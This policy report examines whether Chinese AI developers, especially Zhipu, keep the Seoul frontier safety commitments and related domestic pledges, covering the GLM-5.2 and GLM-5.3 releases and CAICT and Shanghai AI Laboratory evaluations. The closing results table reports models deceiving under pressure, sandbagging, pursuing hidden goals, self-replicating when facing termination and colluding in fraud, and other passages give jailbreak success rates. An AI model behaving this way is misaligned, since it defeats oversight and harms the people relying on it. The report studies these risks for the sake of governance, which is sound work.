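
The Seoul commitments were supposed to make a company decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. A company could satisfy China's binding rules without deciding this, though a developer that relies on its regulator may sincerely see little point in writing its own framework.

A lack of staff was a reasonable excuse for Zhipu not having a framework in February 2025, but it has become a weak one. Zhipu completed its Hong Kong share sale on 8 January 2026, the first by a major Chinese AI developer, at a valuation of about $7 billion. By mid-July the stock market valued it at about $65 billion, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, which is small for that valuation, but a company with at least ten safety engineers can write a document of a few dozen pages in two years.

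There is some evidence that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, is personally concerned about safety. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. This is a striking position for the head of an AI developer, though he risked little by signing because the statement binds nobody. Signing also brought a small benefit, since the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, counts endorsement as one of the indicators in its index.

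### GLM-5.2 and the case for openness

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at that point. Its overall abilities were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December, and its skill at cyberattacks was close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

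Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes more favorable evaluations by the software companies Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. Graphistry's researchers also suggested that Zhipu might have trained the model on the outputs of American models without permission. Zhipu did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and the allegation remains unproven.

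Based on CAISI's figures, Zhipu could argue that GLM-5.2 was too far behind the leading models for the Seoul commitments to cover it. The wording of the commitments allows this argument, though it would be legalistic, since the same model would have been at the frontier the previous winter. It would also be awkward for a company that advertises itself as a rival to the leading developers. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, while CAISI rated it significantly below an older version of Opus on a private software test.

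CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards weaker overall than those of the American models it tested, but stronger in some respects than those of other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI has an interest in the outcome, because it belongs to the department that put Zhipu on the Entity List, but it credited the model where it did well, which makes the criticism more believable. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results may not apply to Zhipu's hosted service, where the company can add filters.

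Zhipu's own publication was narrower. It reported how well GLM-5.2 wrote software but gave no results for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent. Zhipu may have run such tests privately. A buyer or regulator reading about the model would have learned very little about how Zhipu was carrying out the Seoul commitments.

Zhipu did talk about access. Days before it launched GLM-5.2, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model under an export-control directive. In a launch statement reproduced in *GLM-5.2 Is Out* (2026), Zhipu called the sudden restriction of certain frontier models "deeply regrettable" and argued that advanced AI should not be a privilege "subject to revocation at any moment". It did not name Anthropic, but the timing leaves little doubt that it meant the Fable 5 suspension. This was a good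 sales pitch to foreign businesses that had just lost a supplier, because nobody can revoke weights that are already on a customer's own computers.

Zhipu cannot revoke a model's weights after releasing them, even if it discovers a dangerous ability a month later. An open-weight company that took the Seoul pledge seriously would therefore need stricter tests or a wider safety margin than a closed one.

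In an internal memo that Bloomberg reviewed in July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The memo came shortly after Reuters reported that Chinese officials were weighing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models (Popa 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

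Events give Tang's argument some support. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, the platform's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping. Defenders who depend on a few closed models can be refused help in an emergency. But attackers can use open models too. Researchers at the security company Dream reported in August that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, though they did not trace the attack to Zhipu's models. Tang's general case for participation doesn't settle whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, which probably depends on how quickly software owners can fix the flaws that everyone can now find.

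The memo is also mixed evidence about motive. Tang was writing to his own staff, so he was not simply performing for foreign customers. But Zhipu's business depends on open releases, and executives often come to believe in what their company sells.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Zhipu handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. When it introduced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and the training had worked better than planned.

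Zhipu published the results in the model card, a document released with the model. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu wrote under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" that the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. The model's score on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from 77.2 to 84.5 per cent, just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 but remained below those of both American models.

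Zhipu reported these figures itself, but CAISI also ran ExploitBench on the previous model and got 21.4, close to Zhipu's 24.4. That gives some reason to take the new score seriously. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 in CAISI's tests. If the two set-ups are roughly comparable, GLM-5.3 comes close to a model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners since April, including Apple and Cisco.

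Alongside the delay, Zhipu reserved the most sensitive offensive functions for verified users under a programme called Cybersecurity Trusted Access. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also launched Shield of Open Source, which offers free security audits, automated code checks and free use of the model to people who maintain open-source software. Inc. Russia compares this programme to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos Preview with its partners, though Zhipu's version has a wider audience. Zhipu argued that if only a few people hold the most powerful weapon, everyone should have access to the best defence.

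Zhipu also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing open weights. He saw this as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

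The weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. Refusal training is the only safeguard included in downloaded copies, since the screening and user verification apply only on Zhipu's own service. The company acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

The two-week delay gave Zhipu time to improve the refusal training, which should stop casual misuse. It also gave software maintainers a head start on fixing flaws before everyone had the model. This second benefit was probably small, because two weeks is very little time for volunteers to deal with more than a thousand serious vulnerabilities, and a longer delay would have helped more.

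The delay also cost Zhipu little. For those two weeks, people could use GLM-5.3 only through Zhipu, which may even have helped sales. The company also got international press coverage that described its model as nearly as good at hacking as the best American ones. Publishing a test result that shows a dangerous capability is weaker evidence of sincerity when the result is also the main selling point, as it was here. Zhipu also did not commit to getting independent testers' approval before releasing the model.

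Zhipu also tightened its licence for GLM-5.3, a less noticed change that may last longer. GLM-5.2's open-source licence let anyone download the model and sell services based on it. Under the new licence, companies that host the model for others must pass a Zhipu security review once their revenue exceeds a certain level, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). A review could prevent some misuse, but a small host with no safeguards is at least as dangerous as a large one, and a rule that depends on revenue applies mainly to the hosts that compete with Zhipu for customers. Zhipu may have wanted both to prevent misuse and to limit competition.

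Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 is the closest any of the three companies has come to meeting the Seoul commitments. Zhipu assessed the model before releasing the weights, published a worrying result, added safeguards and changed its release plan. But it had not published a risk threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have made it wait longer, or whether any result would have made it keep the weights private. Because Zhipu never defined an intolerable risk, outsiders also could not prove that it had broken its promise to withhold a model that posed one.

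### What Zhipu's customers want

If Zhipu makes safety promises to win customers, data privacy may be one of the promises those customers care about. In September 2026 the company announced a "no data retention" option on its platform for businesses and developers. Under this option, Zhipu will not store customers' inputs or its models' outputs after it has processed a request. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) calls this one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese provider.

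China Daily is a state newspaper and was passing on a company announcement, so the praise is somewhat less credible. But its account of the demand is plausible. A bank that handles clients' records, or a technology company that pastes its source code into a coding assistant, may refuse to use a model if the provider keeps the data. Chinese AI companies now compete on whether they keep customers' data, as well as on price and intelligence.

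These customers are concerned about their own secrets, and Zhipu responded with a specific promise that it can write into a contract. None of them is asking whether Zhipu tests its models for help with biological weapons. Zhipu clearly cares about its reputation abroad, yet it has left its Seoul promise unfulfilled for a long time. The simplest reason may be that its customers aren't asking for a framework. The outsiders who check for one are mainly researchers and a non-profit rather than customers.

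### How the explanations fare

MiniMax and 01.AI could make the commitments at little risk, which is enough to explain everything known about their part in them. Both missed the deadline with no visible consequences. The evidence is thin partly because few people have looked. The Future of Life Institute's index does not grade either company, and without being surveyed, they have no occasion to give answers that contradict their promises. Market access may also have played a part, but supporting that explanation would take some sign that either company used its signature to reassure foreign buyers or investors.

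Until about 2025, the low cost of signing explained Zhipu's decision equally well, but it is a weaker explanation now. Zhipu has filled in two long questionnaires, run an emergency drill and set up a system for verifying security researchers. These steps take staff time, even if they cost little, and a company that only wanted its name on a list would not have taken them.

Market access fits more of Zhipu's record than any other single explanation. Many of the company's activities are visible to foreigners, it promotes its openness to businesses worried about losing access to American models, and it responds quickly when customers want a specific assurance. Market access explains the timing less well, because Zhipu's share sale came twenty months after it signed the commitments, too late for signing to have been an obvious preparation for the sale. Inc. Russia also reports that much of the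 Chinese-language announcement of GLM-5.3 dealt with safety and reducing risk, which suggests that Zhipu was not writing only for foreigners.

Chinese officials are the most likely other audience. There is little sign that Beijing wanted Zhipu's signature in 2024, and Tang used the memo to defend overseas access that officials were thinking of restricting. But by August 2026 Zhipu had good reason to show the government that it could release a powerful open model responsibly. Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration also appeared to be considering rules for open models. The short, well-publicised delay could have been an attempt to persuade both governments that stricter controls were unnecessary. Zhipu has not said so, and this inference is based only on timing.

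Real concern about safety is harder to dismiss as a motive for Zhipu than it was before GLM-5.3. Its chief executive has endorsed a ban on superintelligence, and the company has now changed a release because of a test result. A cynic would reply that Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, gave itself two weeks to deal with the consequences and then published the weights on schedule. Someone who sincerely shares Tang's view of openness might have done the same. A sincere company and a cynical one would act differently if they had a model whose risks they could not reduce in two weeks. The sincere company would keep the weights private while its competitors released theirs, and would lose customers as a result. Zhipu has not yet had to make that choice in public.

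## The December 2024 pledge by seventeen Chinese companies

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Fourteen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, are not on the Seoul list. The other three are the only Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, and two of these, MiniMax and 01.AI, appear to have signed the Chinese pledge first. The domestic pledge is therefore the best evidence of what most of China's large AI developers were willing to promise and why.

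### Who wrote it and who signed

The pledge came out under the name of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry consortium that takes guidance from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, drafted it through the alliance, according to CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. CAICT also runs AIIA's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is AIIA's secretary-general. Companies invited to sign would have known that the invitation came from people close to one of the ministries that shape China's AI rules.

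The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first signatories:

- large technology groups and their affiliates: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance
- language-model start-ups: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- older AI and security companies: SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and 360
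- state-owned telecoms operators: China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom

An English reader could easily overlook two of the start-ups because the translation calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest" and MiniMax "Xiyu". Also missing from the list is Moonshot, a start-up that was then releasing reasoning models competitive with OpenAI's o1. By January 2026, the number of signatories had risen to 22.

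### What the six clauses ask

| Clause | What signatories promise | Nearest part of the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety teams | Name a person responsible for safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic" risk baselines and take appropriate measures when releasing open-source models | Staff and money for safety work; risk thresholds in place of baselines |
| 2. Model testing | Red-team models before each release or update, and test large models in fields such as health care, finance and law | Risk assessment before deployment; red-teaming |
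| 3. Data security | Detect tampering with training data, encrypt operational data and control access to trade secrets and users' files | No close equivalent |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Monitor software and hardware, simulate break-ins and prepare a response to incidents | Protection of model weights |
| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks | Public reporting |
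| 6. Research | Study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings | Safety research and work on global problems |

The largest omission is a risk threshold, meaning a level of danger that a company promises never to accept. The first clause contains only a baseline, which is much weaker because it is a minimum standard that a company wants its models to meet. Signatories of the Chinese pledge choose their own baselines and do not say what they will do if a model fails to meet one. They also have no deadline for publishing a safety framework. Nor do they promise to halt development or withhold a model, although the UK government had publicised that promise in May 2024 as one made by companies "including from China and the UAE".

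The testing clause also directs companies towards different dangers. Customers already use language models in education, finance and law, so the relevant failures would be bad medical advice or a wrong decision on a loan. A company could test thoroughly for these without checking whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon.

The open-source provision, on the other hand, covers something the Seoul text does not mention, and it matters a great deal to companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which give away their model weights. But "appropriate" measures could mean almost anything. CAICT acknowledges in its report that simple safeguards added after a model's release are hard to apply to open models, since harm can arise anywhere along a complicated chain of users and tools. Its example is Ollama, a program people use to run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. By default,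 Ollama left a network port open without requiring a password, which DeepSeek could hardly have prevented by testing its model.

### A foreign idea with domestic roots

The Seoul commitments probably influenced the pledge. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Singer (2025) compared the two texts, found similar promises and sometimes identical language, and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese version. He argues that Chinese officials often prepare to join an international effort by first launching a domestic one in the Communist Party's own vocabulary, because a policy idea lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots. He cites the Global AI Governance Initiative as a precedent, which China launched about two weeks before it signed the declaration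 at Bletchley Park in 2023.

The preamble fits this reading because it is written in standard official language, saying that companies will use "high-level" safety to support "high-quality development". However, some of the pledge's roots are Chinese. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint pledge on industry self-discipline, and in 2022 CAICT published its own AI safety framework. Industry pledges organised by CAICT were therefore familiar before anyone proposed the Seoul commitments. The clauses on data and infrastructure have the weakest foreign counterparts, so they probably owe more to this earlier work than to Seoul.

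Two weeks before the Paris summit, Singer predicted from his theory that more Chinese companies might sign the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the Seoul list ten days after he published. But the other fourteen did not follow, and CAICT still counted only twenty Seoul signatories worldwide in September 2025. The domestic pledge may have been a step towards the international one for two companies, but for DeepSeek, Alibaba and the rest it looks more like a substitute.

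According to Singer, the creators of the Seoul commitments had already approached Chinese firms before the May 2024 summit, having realised that the pledge would mean little without them. Only Zhipu signed. Singer does not name the other firms or report their answers, and he cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

This does not fit well with the explanation that companies sign because signing carries little burden or risk, since nearly every invited company should then have signed. Signing may have been risky for a Chinese company in 2024, because two foreign governments made the request and Beijing had not signalled approval. The invitations may also have come too late for a large company's lawyers, or the thresholds may have put some companies off. Sixteen companies besides Zhipu agreed to a similar but less demanding text once an institute under their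 own ministry made the request. Because the two requests differed in both who made them and what they required, it is impossible to say which difference mattered more.

### Why the thresholds are missing

Singer suggests that thresholds conflicted with China's growth policy. The government wants AI to raise economic output and was anxious to show that it would not repeat its Covid-era regulatory crackdown on technology companies. A list of conditions under which a company must stop work could have looked too restrictive.

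CAICT's report offers some support for this. It describes with apparent approval how governments have moved from worrying about large-scale risks to removing the specific dangers that hold back industry. It presents safety mainly as something companies need to get the technology's economic benefits.

But China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before release, which a government that simply wanted fewer restrictions would not do. This assessment is a heavier burden than a threshold each company sets for itself. CAICT also doesn't seem to object to thresholds in principle. When it asked signatories in early 2025 to describe how they evaluate risk, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which are both built around thresholds. In its January 2026 report, CAICT advises developers to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and again uses OpenAI's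 framework as the example.

A difference in priorities explains the text better. In November 2025, CAICT published a ranking of AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority. It rated loss of control over human-level AI as medium-low, because it considered this very severe but unlikely in the near term. An institute with these views would naturally write a full clause on data security and leave catastrophic thresholds for later. This accounts for both what CAICT added to the Seoul template and what it removed, though the ranking came eleven months after the pledge and may not reflect what the drafters thought at the time.

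The mix of signatories may also have influenced the pledge's content. A promise about frontier models is of little relevance to China Mobile or a facial-recognition company such as Megvii. CAICT could attract a broad membership only with clauses that every company could sign, and data security concerns all of them.

### A safety institute for foreign audiences

Seven weeks after the pledge, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, at a side event at the Paris summit. Its backers presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up to study and test advanced models. CAICT was a founding member, along with Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and four other research bodies. The association later became a second host of the pledge.

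Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions. They thought the government probably backed it mostly because it wanted to take part in those discussions, and that concern about catastrophic risk was a weaker motive.

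The association's resources support that judgement. Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than a hundred staff. CnAISDA had no visible budget or staff of its own in mid-2025, and its website existed only in English. It was not set up to test Chinese models. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

Some of the people behind it are nonetheless worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who helped to build the association, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing. Singer and colleagues describe a small group of such experts who had warned about severe risks for years and used the government's diplomatic ambitions to get an institution. The diplomatic motive and the concern about safety could therefore both be real, though different people hold them.

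China's leaders have also shown concern about AI risk outside diplomacy. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor, and in April a Politburo study session called for systems of risk warning and emergency response. Both call for action by the state at home, so they do not show that officials wanted companies to sign pledges for the same reason. They are also compatible with Carnegie's view that the association was mainly for use abroad.

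In July 2025, CAICT and other members of the association issued a revised pledge, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and four Turing Award winners attended the session where CAICT presented the framework. CAICT's own announcement, reproduced in Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), reports that foreign participants highly praised China's work on voluntary commitments. City News Service's *Open Source Safety Initiatives Unveiled as AI Agents Enter Everyday Business* (2025) reports that CAICT also launched an initiative on the safety of open-source models that week with a United Nations agency, the British Standards Institution and Ant Group.

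The 2025 framework repeats the first five clauses of the 2024 text almost unchanged, revises the clause on research, and adds a seventh clause on international cooperation. Signatories of the 2024 text promised to examine "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The framework replaces this with a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. Misuse is closer to the concerns of the Seoul commitments, but the framework no longer mentions systems that escape control. It still sets no thresholds, although the document that launched CnAISDA in Paris five months earlier had called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might cause catastrophe.

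The Chinese version of the framework describes promises of self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society, while the English version calls them a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community". The Chinese wording is for readers at home, who presumably care more about whether AI is safe for them than about what foreigners think of it. Diplomacy was part of the purpose, but CAICT evidently thought the pledge also needed a domestic justification.

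### What companies disclosed and who checked

CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used to test models. Nobody could compel them to answer, but Concordia AI took the follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation.

In July, eighteen companies disclosed their work under headings that match the six clauses: risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier research. If only signatories took part, they included at least thirteen of the original seventeen, because no more than five companies had joined since. That is a much better response than the Seoul commitments got from their three Chinese signatories, though the comparison somewhat favors CAICT because describing an existing safety team is far easier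 than deciding which risks are intolerable.

The disclosures are the companies' own accounts of good practice. Elsewhere in its report, CAICT describes practices that suggest what Chinese companies consider worth reporting. China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI safety risks, covering its infrastructure and the services it provides and uses. Alibaba checks its products throughout development for compliance on personal data, content, model security and intellectual property. These procedures take staff time, but most would exist without any pledge because Chinese law already regulates content and personal data.

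There is little sign that anyone independently verified the disclosures. CAICT collected them, but it had also drafted the pledge and had an interest in its success. Four signatories, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, helped with CAICT's report on the results. In its July announcement, CAICT said it would use testing and verification, among other means, to carry the framework forward, which suggests that checking was still mostly a plan.

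CAICT does test models, however, and some have done poorly. In 2025 it tested fifteen open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. All three companies had promised to red-team their models before release. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", its best grade. People without expertise got the models to write working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Under more advanced attacks, the models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests.

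The pledge guarantees little, because it commits the companies to testing a model but not to withholding one that tests badly. A company could find every weakness that CAICT found and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge, so CAICT's results do not prove that the companies broke it.

The public also learned little about individual companies. Most of the results are anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), published in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. Customers therefore can't tell which two models did worst. Only four of the fifteen models did better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine were medium or high risk, but readers can't draw any definite conclusion about DeepSeek or Zhipu from the figures.

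For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results. A certificate gives a company a commercial reason to take part. But registration is voluntary, so a company can leave out a model it expects to fail. That makes these tests a weaker check than the ones CAICT runs on models it chooses itself.

### DeepSeek and the disputed second round

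DeepSeek is the most interesting signatory because it has avoided most other public commitments. It signed the Chinese pledge less than a month before its R1 model made it famous abroad, then did not sign the Seoul commitments in February 2025, when foreign attention was at its height. A company that signed pledges to reassure foreign customers would probably have done the opposite. DeepSeek may have thought its low prices and free weights would reassure those customers enough, but then it would not have needed the Chinese pledge for that purpose either.

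Signing required little of DeepSeek, which is enough to explain why it signed in December. CAICT asked, most of DeepSeek's competitors were signing, and the text contained nothing that would delay a release. The company later had good reason to keep officials happy, as Premier Li invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, and Liang then met Xi Jinping. But this attention cannot explain the December signature, which came when DeepSeek was less prominent.

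DeepSeek's conduct since the pledge is hard to judge. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the company as "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments in July 2025, which suggests that it had withdrawn. One published objection is that there was no second round. On this account, the July framework was a plan for AIIA's future work that no company had yet signed, and DeepSeek had just joined other companies in disclosing how it had carried out the first pledge.

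The objection is right on the main point. The framework was written on behalf of the members of CnAISDA, which are universities and research institutes, and its published text lists no companies. The only presenters named in CAICT's announcement are such institutions. DeepSeek's absence is therefore not evidence of its intentions, unless companies endorsed the framework in some way that CAICT did not report. But the framework is more than a work plan, because it has seven clauses worded as promises and its preamble describes them as a code of conduct. CAICT apparently rewrote a company pledge on behalf of institutions that mostly do not sell models, and left it unclear whether the changes bound the original signatories.

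The claim that DeepSeek took part in the July disclosures is plausible, since most of the original signatories must have. Taking part would be modest evidence that it kept the pledge. Outsiders have found faults in its models that thorough testing might have caught. In a joint test of R1, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6 per cent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Researchers at Peking University found that an innocuous prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree, or a string of random characters, could make R1 reason without stopping. Every developer misses some faults, so these don't show that DeepSeek skipped the tests it had promised. But its silence about the dangerous-capability tests it has reportedly run fits poorly with the pledge's clause on sharing research findings.

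### The agent pacts of 2026

By 2026, Chinese companies were signing further pledges, now about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In July, the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents collect and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were the first to sign it, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

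CAICT followed on 4 November with a broader pact at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, an annual event organised by China's main AI regulator. It launched the pact with Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance's Douyin and others, twenty organisations in all. Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) describes eight measures. Companies promise to assess risks, monitor agents while they run, and build in circuit breakers that cut off agents that behave abnormally. Users are to keep final control over important matters.

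The circuit breaker is the closest any of these Chinese pledges comes to a promise to stop. But it applies to one agent that has gone wrong, not to a model too dangerous to release, so the developer would rarely face more than an interrupted task. Signatories will also work towards common technical standards and open interfaces so that agents from different companies can cooperate. A company might join for this commercial reason alone, because it would not want its competitors to settle the standards without it.

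Some features of these pledges fit the diplomatic explanation. Companies, including state-owned ones, sign together, the wording stays close to official language, and foreign inspectors have no role. The July 2025 framework fits especially well. But a pact on personal data or compatible software has little diplomatic value, so a wish to impress other governments cannot fully explain the series of pledges.

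The companies may be preparing for regulation. According to Singer, the recommendations and joint pledge from AIIA's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for China's binding 2021 and 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this would have good reason to sign the 2024 pledge, to influence later rules and avoid being surprised by them. CAICT is already leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk that overlaps with the pledge, including on how companies organise safety teams and control risks. This explanation will be much more plausible if the clauses on testing and disclosure become mandatory in the next few years.

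The pledges offer little evidence of real concern about risk, because none of them makes a company give up anything it wants. Some of the engineers who do the testing surely have that concern. The companies did respond when CAICT asked for details, as Marquis and Qian's study of social responsibility reports would suggest, but so far CAICT has asked mainly for descriptions of existing work. Asking the companies to publish a threshold would be a better test of their motives, especially if some of them agreed before it became compulsory.

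## Shanghai AI Laboratory: a framework from a state-backed research institute

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published the kind of risk thresholds that China's domestic pledge leaves out. In July 2025 it released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI, along with tests of eighteen Chinese and Western models. It had not signed a pledge to do either. The laboratory is not on the Seoul list or among the seventeen original signatories of the Chinese pledge, and the five later signatories that Concordia AI names (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) are all companies. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised a framework but published none.

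The laboratory's missing signatures are weak evidence of reluctance. Organisers wrote both pledges for companies, although another research institute, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, signed the Seoul commitments. The laboratory also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which backed the revised pledge.

The laboratory has much less to sell than a commercial developer, so it is unlikely to have written its framework to attract foreign customers. That makes it a useful case for testing whether real concern about risk can explain safety frameworks. But an institute can have other motives, such as gaining state funding and international standing.

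### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

Concordia AI describes the framework as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, so it is advice to an industry rather than a commitment by the laboratory about its own conduct. It covers six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, reducing the risk and governing the whole process.

The framework sets two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. The lines depend on where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm through it, and what the model can do. For example, a hypothetical model that can correct mistakes in a virology experiment is less dangerous on a monitored service for hospital staff than as a free download, even though its abilities are the same.

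Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the technical report that accompanied the framework, sets out what a developer should do in each zone:

- Green: release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model.
- Red: suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough.

The red zone closely resembles the halt clause in the Seoul commitments. The laboratory's choice of risks is also close to Western practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most company frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and several developers added manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication in 2025. The laboratory tested for all of these except nuclear and radiological threats, and also tested for collusion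 between AI agents.

The laboratory and Concordia AI issued a second version of the framework in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes that version's measures for the yellow zone, which include verifying users' identities, restricting a model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it.

### What the tests found

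The 2025 report covered eight Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten Western ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. The laboratory first measured each model's general abilities, such as coding and mathematics, and then tested for seven severe risks. A second edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated five of the seven risk assessments using thirteen newer models.

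| Risk | What the tests measured | Result in July 2025 | New in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into servers to find hidden text; carrying out an attack without human help | No model crossed the yellow line | Seventeen more complex scenarios; in the server break-ins, models still failed tasks that needed long planning |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Correcting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge and willingness to share it | Most models might be in the yellow zone | No new tests |
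| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
| Deception | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on a test | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Flawed examples making up 1–5 per cent of the data were enough to cause dishonesty on other subjects |
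| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents developed unsafe habits from their own stored memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | A new test in which the agent faces termination |
| Collusion | Groups of agents committing fraud | No zone assigned | No new tests |

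No model crossed a red line in 2025, so no developer had to halt under the framework. The result was convenient for an institute whose government wants rapid AI growth, but the same report showed newer models scoring worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. The laboratory also admitted that it could not settle which zone most models belonged in for biological and chemical weapons without more detailed work on how an attack might happen.

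The framework calls for controlled deployment of models in the yellow zone, but thirteen of the eighteen models were open-weight and already available to download. Most of the eighteen were in the yellow zone for persuasion, almost certainly including some of the open-weight models, whose developers could no longer control who used them.

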